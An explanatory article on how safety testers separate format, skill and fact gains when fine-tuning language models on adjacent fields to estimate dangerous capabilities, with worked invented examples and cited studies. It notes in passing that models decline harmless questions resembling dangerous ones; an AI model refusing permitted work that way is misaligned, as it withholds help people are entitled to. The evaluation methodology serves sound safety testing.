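# Knowledge transfer and skill transfer when language models are fine-tuned on adjacent fields

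## What is the difference between transferring knowledge and transferring skill, and why do safety testers need it?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text will continue. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on discharge letters so that it writes them better. Often the model also gets better at something that the chosen data did not contain, which researchers call transfer.

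In knowledge transfer, a model learns facts from one field that also answer questions in another. In skill transfer, it learns a way of reasoning, planning or troubleshooting that works in both. If a model trained on motorcycle manuals then does better on a quiz about lawnmowers, the score alone cannot show whether it gained knowledge, such as how a carburettor works (many lawnmowers have one), or a skill, such as checking the fuel and then the spark before looking for more expensive faults.

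Safety testers need to distinguish knowledge transfer from skill transfer because they often train a model on one field to judge how dangerous it could become in another. A gain in facts supports a different conclusion from a gain in skill.

### Arguing that a model cannot do something

The judgement usually matters because a developer wants to release the model and has to explain why that is acceptable. The developer can do this with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting where people will use it. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that they are increasingly part of leading AI developers' safety policies.

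The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which holds that the model is acceptable because it cannot do the dangerous task, even when testers try hard to make it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed one for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their central claim was that the model is "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards", and they observed that developers were already relying on such arguments, explicitly or not. Buhl and colleagues expect the argument to stop working as models cross dangerous thresholds. Until then, its advantage is that it doesn't depend on any safeguard working.

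Whether a model "cannot" do a task depends on whether later fine-tuning counts. A model that fails on release day may succeed after somebody else has fine-tuned it for a month. This problem is most serious for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend that developers assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract from such a model through fine-tuning, rather than the model as released. They consider worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before release.

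Buhl and colleagues make some allowance for this in a sample safety case. It allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), and for gains from additional training that uses over a tenth of the computing spent on the original training. Once the model's real gains exceed the allowance, the developer must write a new case. The numbers are illustrative, and Buhl and colleagues list improvements after release among the open questions for inability arguments.

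The European Commission describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must test their models with methods, such as fine-tuning, that match the capabilities of potential misusers.

### Elicitation, and two ways to fine-tune

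This work is generally called capability elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the best performance a model can reach on a task. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) similarly defines it as technical work that enhances a model so that testers can measure the full range of what it can likely attain. Some of this work is basic. The checklist that Britain's AI Security Institute gives its testers covers prompt design, proper tool use, and finding and fixing egregious failures.

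Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* splits a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer specifies a measure of risk, builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or includes easier parts of it, elicits the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolates from the result to the original risk. Fine-tuning belongs to the elicitation step, where the tester trains the model on one set of exercises and measures its performance on another.

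Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on worked examples, each a question with a good answer. At every point in the answer, the model assigns a probability to each word that could come next (strictly, each token, which may be only a piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights to make the words of the worked answer more probable, by lowering the loss L = −Σ log p(wₜ | question, w₁ … wₜ₋₁), where wₜ is the t-th word of that answer. If the answer mentions the boiling point of ethanol, training makes that fact more probable too, whether or not the tester wanted the model to learn it.

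In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This limits which facts the model can learn, because the grader can only reward answers the model produces at least occasionally. Trial and error may be enough to teach the model a new fact when there are four options to choose from, but the model will almost never guess a nine-digit catalogue number, so there is no correct answer to reward.

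Redwood Research warns that imitation understates a model's ability if the model does better with strategies no human would think to demonstrate. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model, before its release. They assumed an adversary with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing and relied mostly on reinforcement learning. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on cybersecurity challenges, but it brought no improvement.

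### Why testers train on a neighbouring field

The most direct test would be to fine-tune the model on the hazardous material and see what it can then do, but both the file of worked answers to dangerous questions and the trained model would be hazards if they leaked. Wallace and colleagues did not release the weights of their fine-tuned models. Custodians also restrict some less hazardous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to be related to biological threats but harmless. Researchers have to apply for access to the collection of documents that goes with the questions.

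Another obstacle, perhaps as common, is the work of preparing training data. Wallace and colleagues report that data for this kind of training need careful curation by experts, and that their own datasets remained small and patchy. For their new troubleshooting test, biologists with doctorates wrote out laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that could not be found online. Of the more than 100 protocols submitted, 52 passed the quality checks. These yielded 156 questions on harmless laboratory work, and 12 experts then took the test to provide a human baseline.

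Goemans and colleagues point out that some attack methods may stay undisclosed for national security reasons, so testers may not even know what their training set lacks. A hostile state may also hold a private database of software vulnerabilities that no tester has seen.

So when testers train a model for a capability test, they use proxy data, which is harmless data used in place of hazardous data. The natural source is an adjacent field, which shares methods or concepts with the target field but not its restricted content. A restricted fact is a specific piece of information about the target field that someone has withheld from the training data, the public or the testers.

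Proxy data are easy to confuse with proxy tasks, and one evaluation may well use both. A proxy task is a harmless task used to test a model in place of a hazardous one, while proxy data are harmless material used to train it in place of hazardous data. Goemans and colleagues state that a developer using proxy tasks replaces a claim about real-world ability with a claim about test scores, and must then argue that the tasks are representative. Using proxy data requires a similar argument that a model trained on the substitute ends up about as capable as one trained on the real data. The proxy gap is how far the first model scores below the second. Testers without the hazardous data cannot measure this gap directly, and how strongly a low score supports an inability argument depends on the gap's size.

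### Four parts of one answer

The likely size of the gap depends on what a good answer consists of. Here is an invented laboratory question.

*A student boils sugar water to sterilise it, takes it off the heat, stirs in dried baker's yeast at once and leaves the flask overnight at 30 °C. By morning nothing has grown. A pinch of yeast from the same packet froths within minutes in lukewarm water with the same sugar. In one sentence, name the step that went wrong and give the reason.*

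The student added the yeast before the boiled liquid had cooled, and the heat killed it. To reach this answer, a model first has to recall the fact that baker's yeast dies at around 55 to 60 °C.

The model also has to reason through the protocol, tracking the state of the flask from one step to the next. Liquid just off the boil is still near 100 °C, and the yeast goes in before it cools. By the time the flask reaches 30 °C, which would suit the yeast, it is too late. None of this is in the question, so the model has to work it out from the order of the steps.

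Diagnosing the failed step means working backward from the outcome to its cause. Yeast can fail to grow for many reasons, such as a stale packet or a cold room. The pinch that frothed rules out a problem with the packet or the sugar, and the overnight temperature rules out a cold room. A model could give the correct lethal temperature, follow every step correctly and still attribute the failure to the packet, because stale yeast is such a familiar explanation.

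Last, the model has to give the answer in the expected form. A strict grader may give no credit for four paragraphs of baking advice that mention the right cause only in the third. A format gain is a rise in score that comes from learning to answer in the form the test requires, and it can be large. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four options scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing.

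Now suppose the testers may not use any text about yeast, so they train the model on records of failed yoghurt batches instead. Yoghurt makers heat milk and let it cool before adding a live culture, which dies if added too early. From these records, a model could plausibly learn to check whether a liquid had cooled and to use a comparison batch to rule out suspects. It could also learn to give a one-sentence verdict if all the exercises end with one. The records would not include the temperature at which yeast dies, 55 to 60 °C, but the model might not need this figure, since near-boiling liquid kills most living things.

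A small change to the question removes that possibility. Suppose a yeast strain called Marlow 7 stops growing above 26 °C, and that number appears only in the supplier's leaflet. This time the student cools the liquid properly but leaves the flask at 30 °C, and again nothing grows. A yoghurt-trained model might well suspect the temperature, but it could not learn the 26 °C limit from any number of yoghurt records.

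Actual evaluations separate these components only roughly. Wallace and colleagues used different question sets for tacit knowledge, for errors in protocols and for troubleshooting. Their fine-tuned model did well on written questions about biology but stayed below the human experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. Most of its improvement in biology came from no longer declining to answer and from having a web browser. Willingness to answer is not one of the four components, so testers have to subtract its effect before they attribute the remaining improvement to them. The browser changes a closed-book test, in which the model must recall the facts it needs, into an open-book test, in which someone or something supplies them.

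### The claim, and which parts of it need evidence

A model may fail to give the 26 °C figure because the fact is latent, meaning the model has stored it but does not produce it under ordinary questioning. The fact may also be absent, meaning the model never learned it and no questioning can bring it out.

The claim to be tested is that training on adjacent data may reproduce the gains in skill that the real data would have brought, but not the restricted facts. Part of this follows from logic, so no experiment could overturn it. If a fact is absent from both the model and the adjacent data, and nobody could work it out from the two together, then fine-tuning on those data cannot supply it except by a lucky guess. O'Brien and colleagues came close to illustrating this. They trained models from scratch on text from which they had filtered material related to biological threats, then fine-tuned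 them on general Wikipedia text, and the models' scores on the threat-related questions did not change. However, general Wikipedia text is hardly an adjacent field, and a closely related field would be a harder test.

Whether these conditions hold is an empirical question. Developers seldom know exactly what a model was trained on, so it may have already learned a fact they think it lacks, even if it doesn't readily produce it. Neighbouring fields also overlap, so a harmless textbook may state or imply facts the testers thought they had left out. Experiments must also establish whether skill transfers between fields at all, and some researchers doubt that training can teach a manner of answering without also teaching facts.

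It is also unclear how much a dangerous task depends on restricted facts. Wallace and colleagues remark that many harmful capabilities come from synthesising knowledge of the world rather than from reasoning. If they are right, proxy data leave out the part that matters most. But they make this remark in their list of limitations and did not measure it. Their closest evidence is that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, another OpenAI model, even though the developers had roughly halved several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's training data. But gpt-oss was still trained on the facts in those sources, only less often, so the comparison does not show how a model would do without them.

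Some misusers will not need the model to have memorized the fact. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did well on open-book questions, where the prompt included the relevant passage. Someone who has the supplier's leaflet can type in the 26 °C and wants the model for its skill.

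## How can a gain in score be divided into format, skill and facts?

When a fine-tuned model scores higher on a test, the single score doesn't show what improved. Finding out takes several more runs, each of which changes one thing.

### The runs to compare

The tester first gives the target test to the base model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning being studied. The tester then gives it to a fresh copy of the base model that has had format practice, which is training on questions laid out like those of the target test but on an unrelated subject. If the test asks for one sentence that names a failed step and gives the reason, the practice questions might ask for one sentence that names a deposed king and gives the reason for his fall. They should not ask why a cake failed to rise, since that would also be practice in diagnosis. Finally, the tester gives the test to the model fine-tuned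 on the adjacent field.

Two more measurements concern facts. The first is a fact quiz. Before and after fine-tuning, the tester gives the model short, direct questions about the target field, with no protocol to follow. The second is an open-book run of the target test, in which the model has access to the facts. If it still gets an answer wrong, it must lack something other than the facts.

The tester also has to count refusals. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and the models sometimes decline harmless questions that look similar. A refusal usually scores zero, like a wrong answer. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a test's questions correctly but declines a third of those. It scores 40%. If fine-tuning happens to stop the refusals, the score rises to 60% although the model has gained no ability. OpenAI's researchers found that this explained part of gpt-oss's improvement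 in biology.

A grader can record refusals separately from the quality of answers. For one set of free-text answers, O'Brien and colleagues had the grading model record whether each answer was a refusal, then rate its correctness and specificity on separate five-point scales.

### An invented example

Suppose testers want to know how much training on yeast protocols would improve a model's ability to troubleshoot cultures of the harmless bacteria that sour milk. All versions of the model answer every question, so refusals don't affect the scores. The yeast exercises end in the same kind of one-sentence answer as the test.

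| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model on the bacterial-culture test | 30% |
| Base model after format practice | 41% |
| Model fine-tuned on yeast protocols | 52% |
| Fact quiz on bacteria, before training | 35% |
| Fact quiz on bacteria, after training | 35% |

The yeast training raised the score by 22 points. Format practice without any biology raised it by 11, so the testers can attribute 11 points to format. The score on the fact quiz did not change, so the model probably did not learn new facts about bacteria, at least not the ones in the quiz. That leaves 11 points for skill or better recall.

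An unchanged quiz score does not rule out better recall, because recalling a fact on request is easier than recalling it at the right moment. A model may correctly answer that a bacterium needs oxygen, yet overlook this when it reads about growing the bacterium in a tightly stoppered flask. Training on protocols could teach the model to recall such facts when they matter without changing its quiz score.

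The open-book run can separate skill from recall. The testers attach a sheet of the relevant facts to every question and run both the format-practised model and the yeast-trained one. If they score 60% and 71%, the yeast-trained model still leads by 11 points with the same facts available to both, which suggests skill. If both score about 70%, the yeast-trained model's earlier lead came from recall, and the sheet has removed it. The testers can take the facts from a textbook or extract them from a model.

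They also need enough questions. With 300 questions, the 11-point difference between 41% and 52% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 3 to 19. With 100 questions the range would run from about −3 to 25, and the testers couldn't be sure that anything beyond format had improved. (Comparing the two models question by question usually narrows the range somewhat.)

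### Why the parts need not add up

The split into 11 and 11 depends on the order of subtraction. To get a mark, the model has to find the right diagnosis and state it in a form the grader accepts. Suppose the base model finds the right diagnosis for 50% of the questions and puts 60% of its answers in an acceptable form. If the two are independent, it scores 0.50 × 0.60 = 30%. Format practice raises the share in acceptable form to 82%, which gives 0.50 × 0.82 = 41%. Yeast training has the same effect on form and also raises the share of correct diagnoses to about 63%, which gives 0.63 × 0.82 ≈ 52%.

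If a training set improved only the diagnoses, the score would be 0.63 × 0.60, or about 38%, a gain of 8 points. Improving the format afterwards would add the remaining 14. The 22 points therefore split into 11 for format and 11 for skill if the testers measure format first, but 14 for format and 8 for skill if they measure skill first. Both splits are valid, because about 3 of the points come from having both improvements together. Better diagnoses raise the score more when the model already states them properly. Testers who report such a split should give the order in which they measured the parts.

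Facts complicate this further, because a model with only the fact or only the reasoning cannot answer a question that requires both. If a model has good reasoning but few facts, more training in reasoning may not raise its score on a closed-book test but may raise it a great deal on an open-book one.

The subtraction also assumes that yeast training teaches the format as effectively as the practice set did. If it doesn't, the fine-tuned model loses marks for format, and the testers underestimate its gain in skill. They can avoid this by giving both models format practice before comparing them.

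### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, proposed this kind of correction for a different purpose, to compare models from different developers fairly. They used "training on the test task" to describe how developers increasingly use what they know about the test tasks during training. They distinguished it from training on the test data, where the actual questions leak into the training set. Training on the test task is not cheating, as training on the test data is, but it still makes scores hard to compare because some developers do more of it than others.

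The cases that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 academic and professional subjects. Newer models seemed to score higher than older ones with the same amount of computing. When they fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it, the newer and older models fell on the same curve. Some abilities had also seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size. After the fine-tuning, accuracy on MMLU began to rise in much smaller models, which suggests that the small models already contained some of the answers but could not produce them in the exam's format.

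If unequal practice distorts scores, it should also make different tests rank models differently. By his own account, Zhang (2026) checked this on 61 models and 24 tests. He measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two tests put every pair of models in the same order and 0 when they agree on only half of the pairs. Without practice, the average τ was 0.52, so two tests typically ordered about one pair in four differently. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports that strong disagreement within a family of models gave way to near-perfect agreement once every model had practised on each test's task.

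The practice set is hard to choose because it should resemble the test in form and teach nothing else, and for many tests no such set exists. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on four different sets of 1,000 worked examples each. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on which practice set they used. If a tester subtracted a "format" score obtained this way from the total gain, the remainder would vary by the same amount.

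Wang and Heckel therefore devised a method that needs only one question with a known answer. It has two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage trains the model repeatedly on that question and rewards it for giving the correct answer in the required form. The second stage uses the test's own questions without the answer key. The model answers each question 32 times, and training treats the most common answer as correct and makes it more likely. Without the answer key, this stage can only strengthen answers that the model already tends to give.

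They applied the method to base models and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27.07 points higher than the base model. After every model had been through both stages, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model outscored several of the fine-tuned versions.

The effect can be large. A smaller Llama model's published score on MATH500 was 0.6% before fine-tuning and 50.0% afterwards. After the two stages, the base model scored 40.52%, against 46.27% for the fine-tuned version, so the gap shrank from 49.4 points to 5.75. The base model could hardly have improved that much by voting among its own answers if it had really been able to solve only 0.6% of the problems.

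The method also raised scores on a medical test, in which a model must diagnose a patient from their history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports. Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, rose from 21.9%, which is worse than random guessing, to 42.3% after the two stages. MedGemma-3-4B, which Google had adapted for medicine, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Two Qwen models became about as accurate as the doctors in an earlier study. The only new medical knowledge the models received from clinicians was the answer to one case.

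### How much of this is really format?

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning actually reflect familiarity with the task. They trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same, which rules out the explanation that the models had merely adapted to the particular questions.

A stronger objection is that the second stage, 300 steps of training on mathematics problems, may well teach more than the form of the answer. A model could learn to check its working, or to stop choosing unreliable methods, because such habits make its answers agree with one another more often. If so, the base model caught up partly by gaining skill, and the apparent format gain includes some of the skill that the testers wanted to measure. When Wang and Heckel tried each stage alone on MATH500, the second improved results more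 than the first. A single worked question can teach the form of an answer but little else, so this result suggests that the second stage taught more than form.

On the medical test, however, the second stage failed without the first. One small model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because a model that always gives the same answer always matches its own majority vote. Wang and Heckel acknowledge that majority voting is also unsuitable for tasks such as programming, where correct answers need not resemble each other. The published scores for the fine-tuned models came from other researchers' set-ups, so the gaps before and after practice are not quite comparable. The fine-tuned Llama model's score fell by almost 4 points between the two measurements.

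The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, however, kept a consistent lead over the base models after both had been through the two stages. DeepSeek made them by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's worked answers. Training on a set of expert protocols, as a tester does, is closer to distillation than to reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, so this exception matters for proxy data.

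Evidence from inside the models also suggests that training in reasoning changes more than the form of answers. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) compared base models with reasoning-trained ones, at sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and found that the reasoning-trained models moved through more distinct internal stages as they worked. Transplanting this pattern into base models improved their performance on difficult problems. This is compatible with Wang and Heckel's finding if the base model already has the necessary abilities but seldom uses them in the right order. Fine-tuning and Wang and Heckel's practice would then both produce this order, and whether to call this skill or familiarity is partly a matter of definition.

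A safety tester should treat narrow practice on an unrelated subject as giving a low estimate of the format gain, and practice on the test's own questions as giving a high one. If the two estimates are far apart, the tester should report both.

The same ambiguity arises in research on transfer between languages. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) suggests that apparent transfer of ability from one language to another may often be a better fit with the format of the test. *How2Everything* (2026), which tests models on everyday instructions, uses two checks that don't require practice sets. If a gain is mostly format, it should also appear in a half-trained model, and it should be about the same for topics that the training did and did not cover.

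*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports a real result similar to the fact quiz in the yeast example. It describes fine-tuning a very small model to choose among fixed options. The model's accuracy at sorting bank customers' requests into a long list of categories rose from 22.2% to 60.5%, largely because it had learned to answer in the required form. Its scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, barely changed with any amount of training. This is roughly what one would expect, since the training data contained nothing resembling either test, but it shows that a model's score on a task can rise a lot without the model learning more facts.

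### When the format carries over and does harm

A model can also carry the wrong format into a test, which lowers its score without changing its ability. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) gives the clearest case. It tests three skills taught in a first logic course: translating a sentence into logical notation, building a countermodel, and judging validity. A countermodel is a small imaginary world where an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false. To judge validity, the model has to pick which of six possible conclusions must follow from the given premises.

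In principle, someone who can translate sentences and build countermodels has the skills needed to judge validity. Rabern and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 100,000 examples of translation and 100,000 of countermodels, and tested it on 300 questions of each kind. Training on translation alone raised the translation score from 8.3% to 95.0%, and training on countermodels alone raised the countermodel score from zero to 23.0%. But after training on both, accuracy at judging validity fell from 36.7% to 21.3%.

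The model's score appears to have fallen mainly because it more often failed to choose an answer, rather than because its judgement got worse. Rabern and colleagues found that 97.3% of responses chose one of the six conclusions before training, but only 61.0% did afterwards. The model had learned in training to write out long derivations, and many of these repeated themselves or copied out the six conclusions without choosing any. Among the responses that did choose one, 37.7% were correct before training and 35.0% after it.

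The score is the product of these two shares. If only the share of resolved responses had changed, the score would have been 0.610 × 0.377, or about 23%, so the format accounts for nearly 14 of the 15 lost points. (Taking the change in accuracy first gives the format a little under 13, for the reason explained above.)

This calculation could hide a decline in the trained model's judgement, because the questions it managed to answer may have been easier than the rest. Running both models again with a prompt that forces a choice would show whether its judgement got worse. Even so, the experiment provides no evidence that the two skills helped with the third. Training on translation alone raised validity accuracy by 3 points, which is within the margin of error for 300 questions. Rabern and colleagues say they expected some drift towards the format of the training tasks, because their training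 data included no validity questions and no general instructions.

This kind of error harms an inability argument more than an inflated score does. A tester who trained on adjacent data and looked only at the final accuracy would have reported that the model had become less capable, when a few hundred examples in the right format might have recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The problem is probably common. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training on any one of its tasks lowered the base model's score on all the others, though this alone does not show whether the models had lost ability or only the habit of answering properly. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned models either to classify texts or to write them. Models trained to classify did 61.4% worse on average at writing tasks than models without fine-tuning, but models trained to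 write were no worse at classifying. Sun and Dredze caution that the base model had only been guessing at the classification tasks, so its score there had little room to fall.

Small changes in the format of training examples can determine whether a model keeps its written reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning in a marked section before they answer, but most training sets contain only answers. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) compared fine-tuning Llama-R1-8B on examples with an empty reasoning section and on examples with no such section. After fine-tuning, the model still produced well-formed reasoning on 71% of chemistry questions with the empty section and on none without it. Models could keep learning the new task while losing their written reasoning, so a tester who looked only at the answers might not have noticed. A safety tester who fine-tunes on answers copied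 from a protocol collection could therefore disable the skill that the test is meant to measure.

### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests mostly avoid responses that never settle on an answer, but a model can answer correctly without knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, for example, it can pick the longest option. O'Brien and colleagues looked for other shortcuts by giving three large models the four options without the question. The models picked the right option between 50% and 55% of the time, about twice as often as by guessing.

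One of their failed experiments shows why this matters for the fact quiz. They tested whether teaching their filtered models false biology would keep them ignorant for longer, using scientific papers that another model had rewritten so that the advanced material was wrong. Training on these papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions, even though incorrect facts should not, in theory, teach correct ones.

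O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false text made the models more attentive to biological vocabulary, which helped them exploit patterns in the answer options. The false text may also have taught them something true. The instructions for one of its two versions were to leave common knowledge intact and change only material at college level or above, so some correct elementary biology remained. Either way, a higher score on a multiple-choice fact quiz does not prove that a model has learned the facts being tested.

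O'Brien and colleagues built two stricter sets of questions in response. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three large models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they used a cloze test, in which the model reads the question without the lettered options. Its choice is whichever of the four answers it assigns the highest probability as a continuation, after a correction for length. This set has 1,076 questions, because the rest made no sense without visible options ("all of the above", for example).

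On the full set, their unfiltered model scored 52.79% and the most heavily filtered one 39.91%, a difference of about 13 points. On the 868 harder questions, the scores were 43.20% and 34.68%, a difference of less than 9 points. So part of the apparent effect of filtering came from the questions with shortcuts. But the heavily filtered model did 24 points worse than the unfiltered one on those questions, which suggests that they test knowledge as well as a knack for spotting the right option. Someone who knows some biology can often tell which of four statements is true without seeing the question, so removing such questions also removes some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

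The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze questions, which is good evidence that they lacked the facts, but models that have the facts also do badly in this format. Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such filtering, fell from 72.43% on the full WMDP-Bio set to 46.28% on the cloze questions. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, put the same questions to 22 models in both formats, and average accuracy on MMLU was 63.6% with lettered options and 40.1% without them. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage, accuracy was instead higher without letters, at 70.8% compared with 34.4%. Much of Llama's fall on WMDP-Bio may therefore reflect how poorly the cloze format suits exam questions, and not only the loss of shortcuts.

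Asking for a written answer would remove the options but make the test harder in other ways. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) tested one model's grasp of analogies at each stage of its original training. The model showed the ability earlier when it had to choose between answers than when it had to produce one. A written quiz might therefore underestimate how many facts a half-capable model knows, and a multiple-choice quiz might overestimate it, so using both gives the tester a range.

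O'Brien and colleagues also ran the format-practice comparison. They worried that filtering had removed so many biology questions from the training text that the filtered models had too little practice with exam questions. So they trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after screening out the relevant biology. On the 868 harder questions, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered model's rose from 33.87% to 35.83%. The gap stayed at almost 10 points, so lack of practice could not explain it.

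The two-point format gain for the models of O'Brien and colleagues is much smaller than the 40 points that Wang and Heckel found for the Llama model. This is probably because the original training of O'Brien and colleagues' models already included more than 28 million documents of questions and instructions, which left them little to learn about taking tests. A format gain measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the gain on another, and testers have to run the comparison again for each model they assess.

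## Does a way of reasoning learned in one field help in another?

A way of reasoning learned in one branch of mathematics can help a model in another, and it helps more than training on the target branch with the wrong method. It is much less clear whether this also holds between neighbouring sciences, because few researchers have tested it.

In the earlier example, the yoghurt records shared a method with the yeast question, while a history of yeast strains would have shared its subject. Testers who can use only one training set have to guess which similarity matters more, and they usually choose by subject. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*. Mathematics suits the comparison because its problems require few obscure facts, so a gain is unlikely to come from knowledge.

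### Crossing two topics with two methods

The topics were probability and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. One method was to look for an invariant, a quantity that stays the same while other things change. Each time you snap a piece of chocolate in two, you add one piece, so the number of pieces minus the number of snaps is always one, and breaking a bar into its 24 squares always takes 23 snaps. The other method was double counting, which means counting the same thing in two ways. If ten guests each take part in three handshakes, counting by guest gives 30, but this counts every handshake twice, so there were 15.

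Goudarzi and colleagues had four groups of 500 problems, one for each combination of two topics and two methods. They used each group in turn as the target, and compared a copy of the model fine-tuned on the other group with the same method to a copy fine-tuned on the other group with the same topic.

| Target | Training set with the same method | Training set with the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, invariants | Combinatorics, invariants | Probability, double counting |
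| Probability, double counting | Combinatorics, double counting | Probability, invariants |
| Combinatorics, invariants | Probability, invariants | Combinatorics, double counting |
| Combinatorics, double counting | Probability, double counting | Combinatorics, invariants |

Neither copy trained on any problems from the target group. The result for each target is the contrast

δ = A(same method → target) − A(same topic → target),

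where A is the percentage of target problems that the fine-tuned model answers correctly. They trained every copy three times with different random seeds, then averaged δ over the four targets and three seeds to get one figure per model.

With only the top row of the table, the training set with the same method might have produced higher scores just because its solutions were better written. Rotating the target removes this problem, since each group appears once in each column. Suppose the problems on probability with invariants are so good that training on them adds 6 points to the score on any target. This raises δ by 6 when the target is combinatorics with invariants and lowers it by 6 when the target is probability with double counting, so the average δ doesn't change.

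More generally, the argument assumes that a score is a sum of separate effects:

A(source → target) = μ + u(source) + v(target) + w(source, target).

μ is the overall average, u is how good a training set is for any target, v is how easy the target is, and w is what is specific to that pairing of training set and target. The v terms cancel within each δ because both copies take the same test, and the u terms cancel in the average over the four targets. This leaves w, which includes the effect of a shared method or topic and of any other resemblance between the two groups.

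### The advantage of a shared method

Goudarzi and colleagues tested five models. Training with the same method beat training on the same topic by an average of 10.8 points. The gap ranged from 8.2 points for Gemma to 16.2 for Qwen, and same-method training did better in all 20 combinations of model and target.

They repeated the experiment with 800 new problems, pairing both number theory and geometry with two other methods. One method, the complement, is to count the unwanted cases and subtract them from the total. The other is the pigeonhole principle, which implies, for example, that at least two of any 13 people were born in the same month. The same method again did better in all 20 combinations, by an average of 14.3 points.

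Adding more training problems on the same topic did not make up for a difference in method. In a smaller check with one seed, Goudarzi and colleagues increased the training set from 150 problems to 450. The gain over the untrained model rose from 9.7 to 13.3 points when the training problems shared the test problems' method, but stayed at around 2 points when they shared only the topic.

Training on the same topic made Qwen worse, by an average of 6.3 points in the first experiment and 11.7 in the second. Its score on geometry problems that use the pigeonhole principle fell from 65.5% to 36.7% after it was trained on geometry problems that use complements. A tester who chose proxy data by subject could therefore conclude that a model had little potential, when the training had pushed it towards an unsuitable method.

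Superficial resemblance between the questions cannot explain why the method mattered more than the topic, because the problems that shared a topic looked more like the target. Goudarzi and colleagues measured this resemblance by overlap in wording and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In the second experiment, the average similarity between a target problem and its closest match was 0.727 for the same topic and 0.544 for the same method.

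However, they compared only the questions, while the models also trained on worked solutions. Solutions that use the same method probably resemble one another, so what carried over may have been closer to a recipe than to a general habit of thought. In the second experiment, the advantage averaged about 25 points on pigeonhole problems and only 4 on complement problems. Many pigeonhole problems have the same solution, which is to take the number of boxes and add one. (The rotation removes differences in data quality only from the overall average, so these separate figures are less reliable.)

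### How far the result reaches

Four of the five models started with at most 4% of the answers correct on every target. Goudarzi and colleagues acknowledge that such low scores partly depend on the prompt and on how the grader finds the final answer, so some of the later improvement may come from learning the answer format. This effect cancels out of δ as long as both training sets teach the format equally well. But a score of 1% can barely fall, so these four models could not have shown much harm from training on the same topic. Only Qwen, which started at between 28% and 45% in the first experiment, had room for a large drop. A model dangerous enough to worry safety testers will probably be more like Qwen in this respect.

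Each problem was also meant to be solved by a single method. A large language model wrote the problems and then solved each one eight more times without being told which method to use. Goudarzi and colleagues kept a problem only if three other models all classified its solutions as using the intended method. Practical problems usually call for a mix of methods. Finding out why a culture failed, for example, may require following the order of the steps, comparing two batches and doing a rough calculation.

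The models had between 4 and 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and a larger model may already be able to use all four methods. Using mathematics makes the experiment clear but limits what it can show about fields that depend on facts, because a shared method could not supply a fact such as the 26 °C limit of the invented yeast Marlow 7.

### What happens when the real data are added

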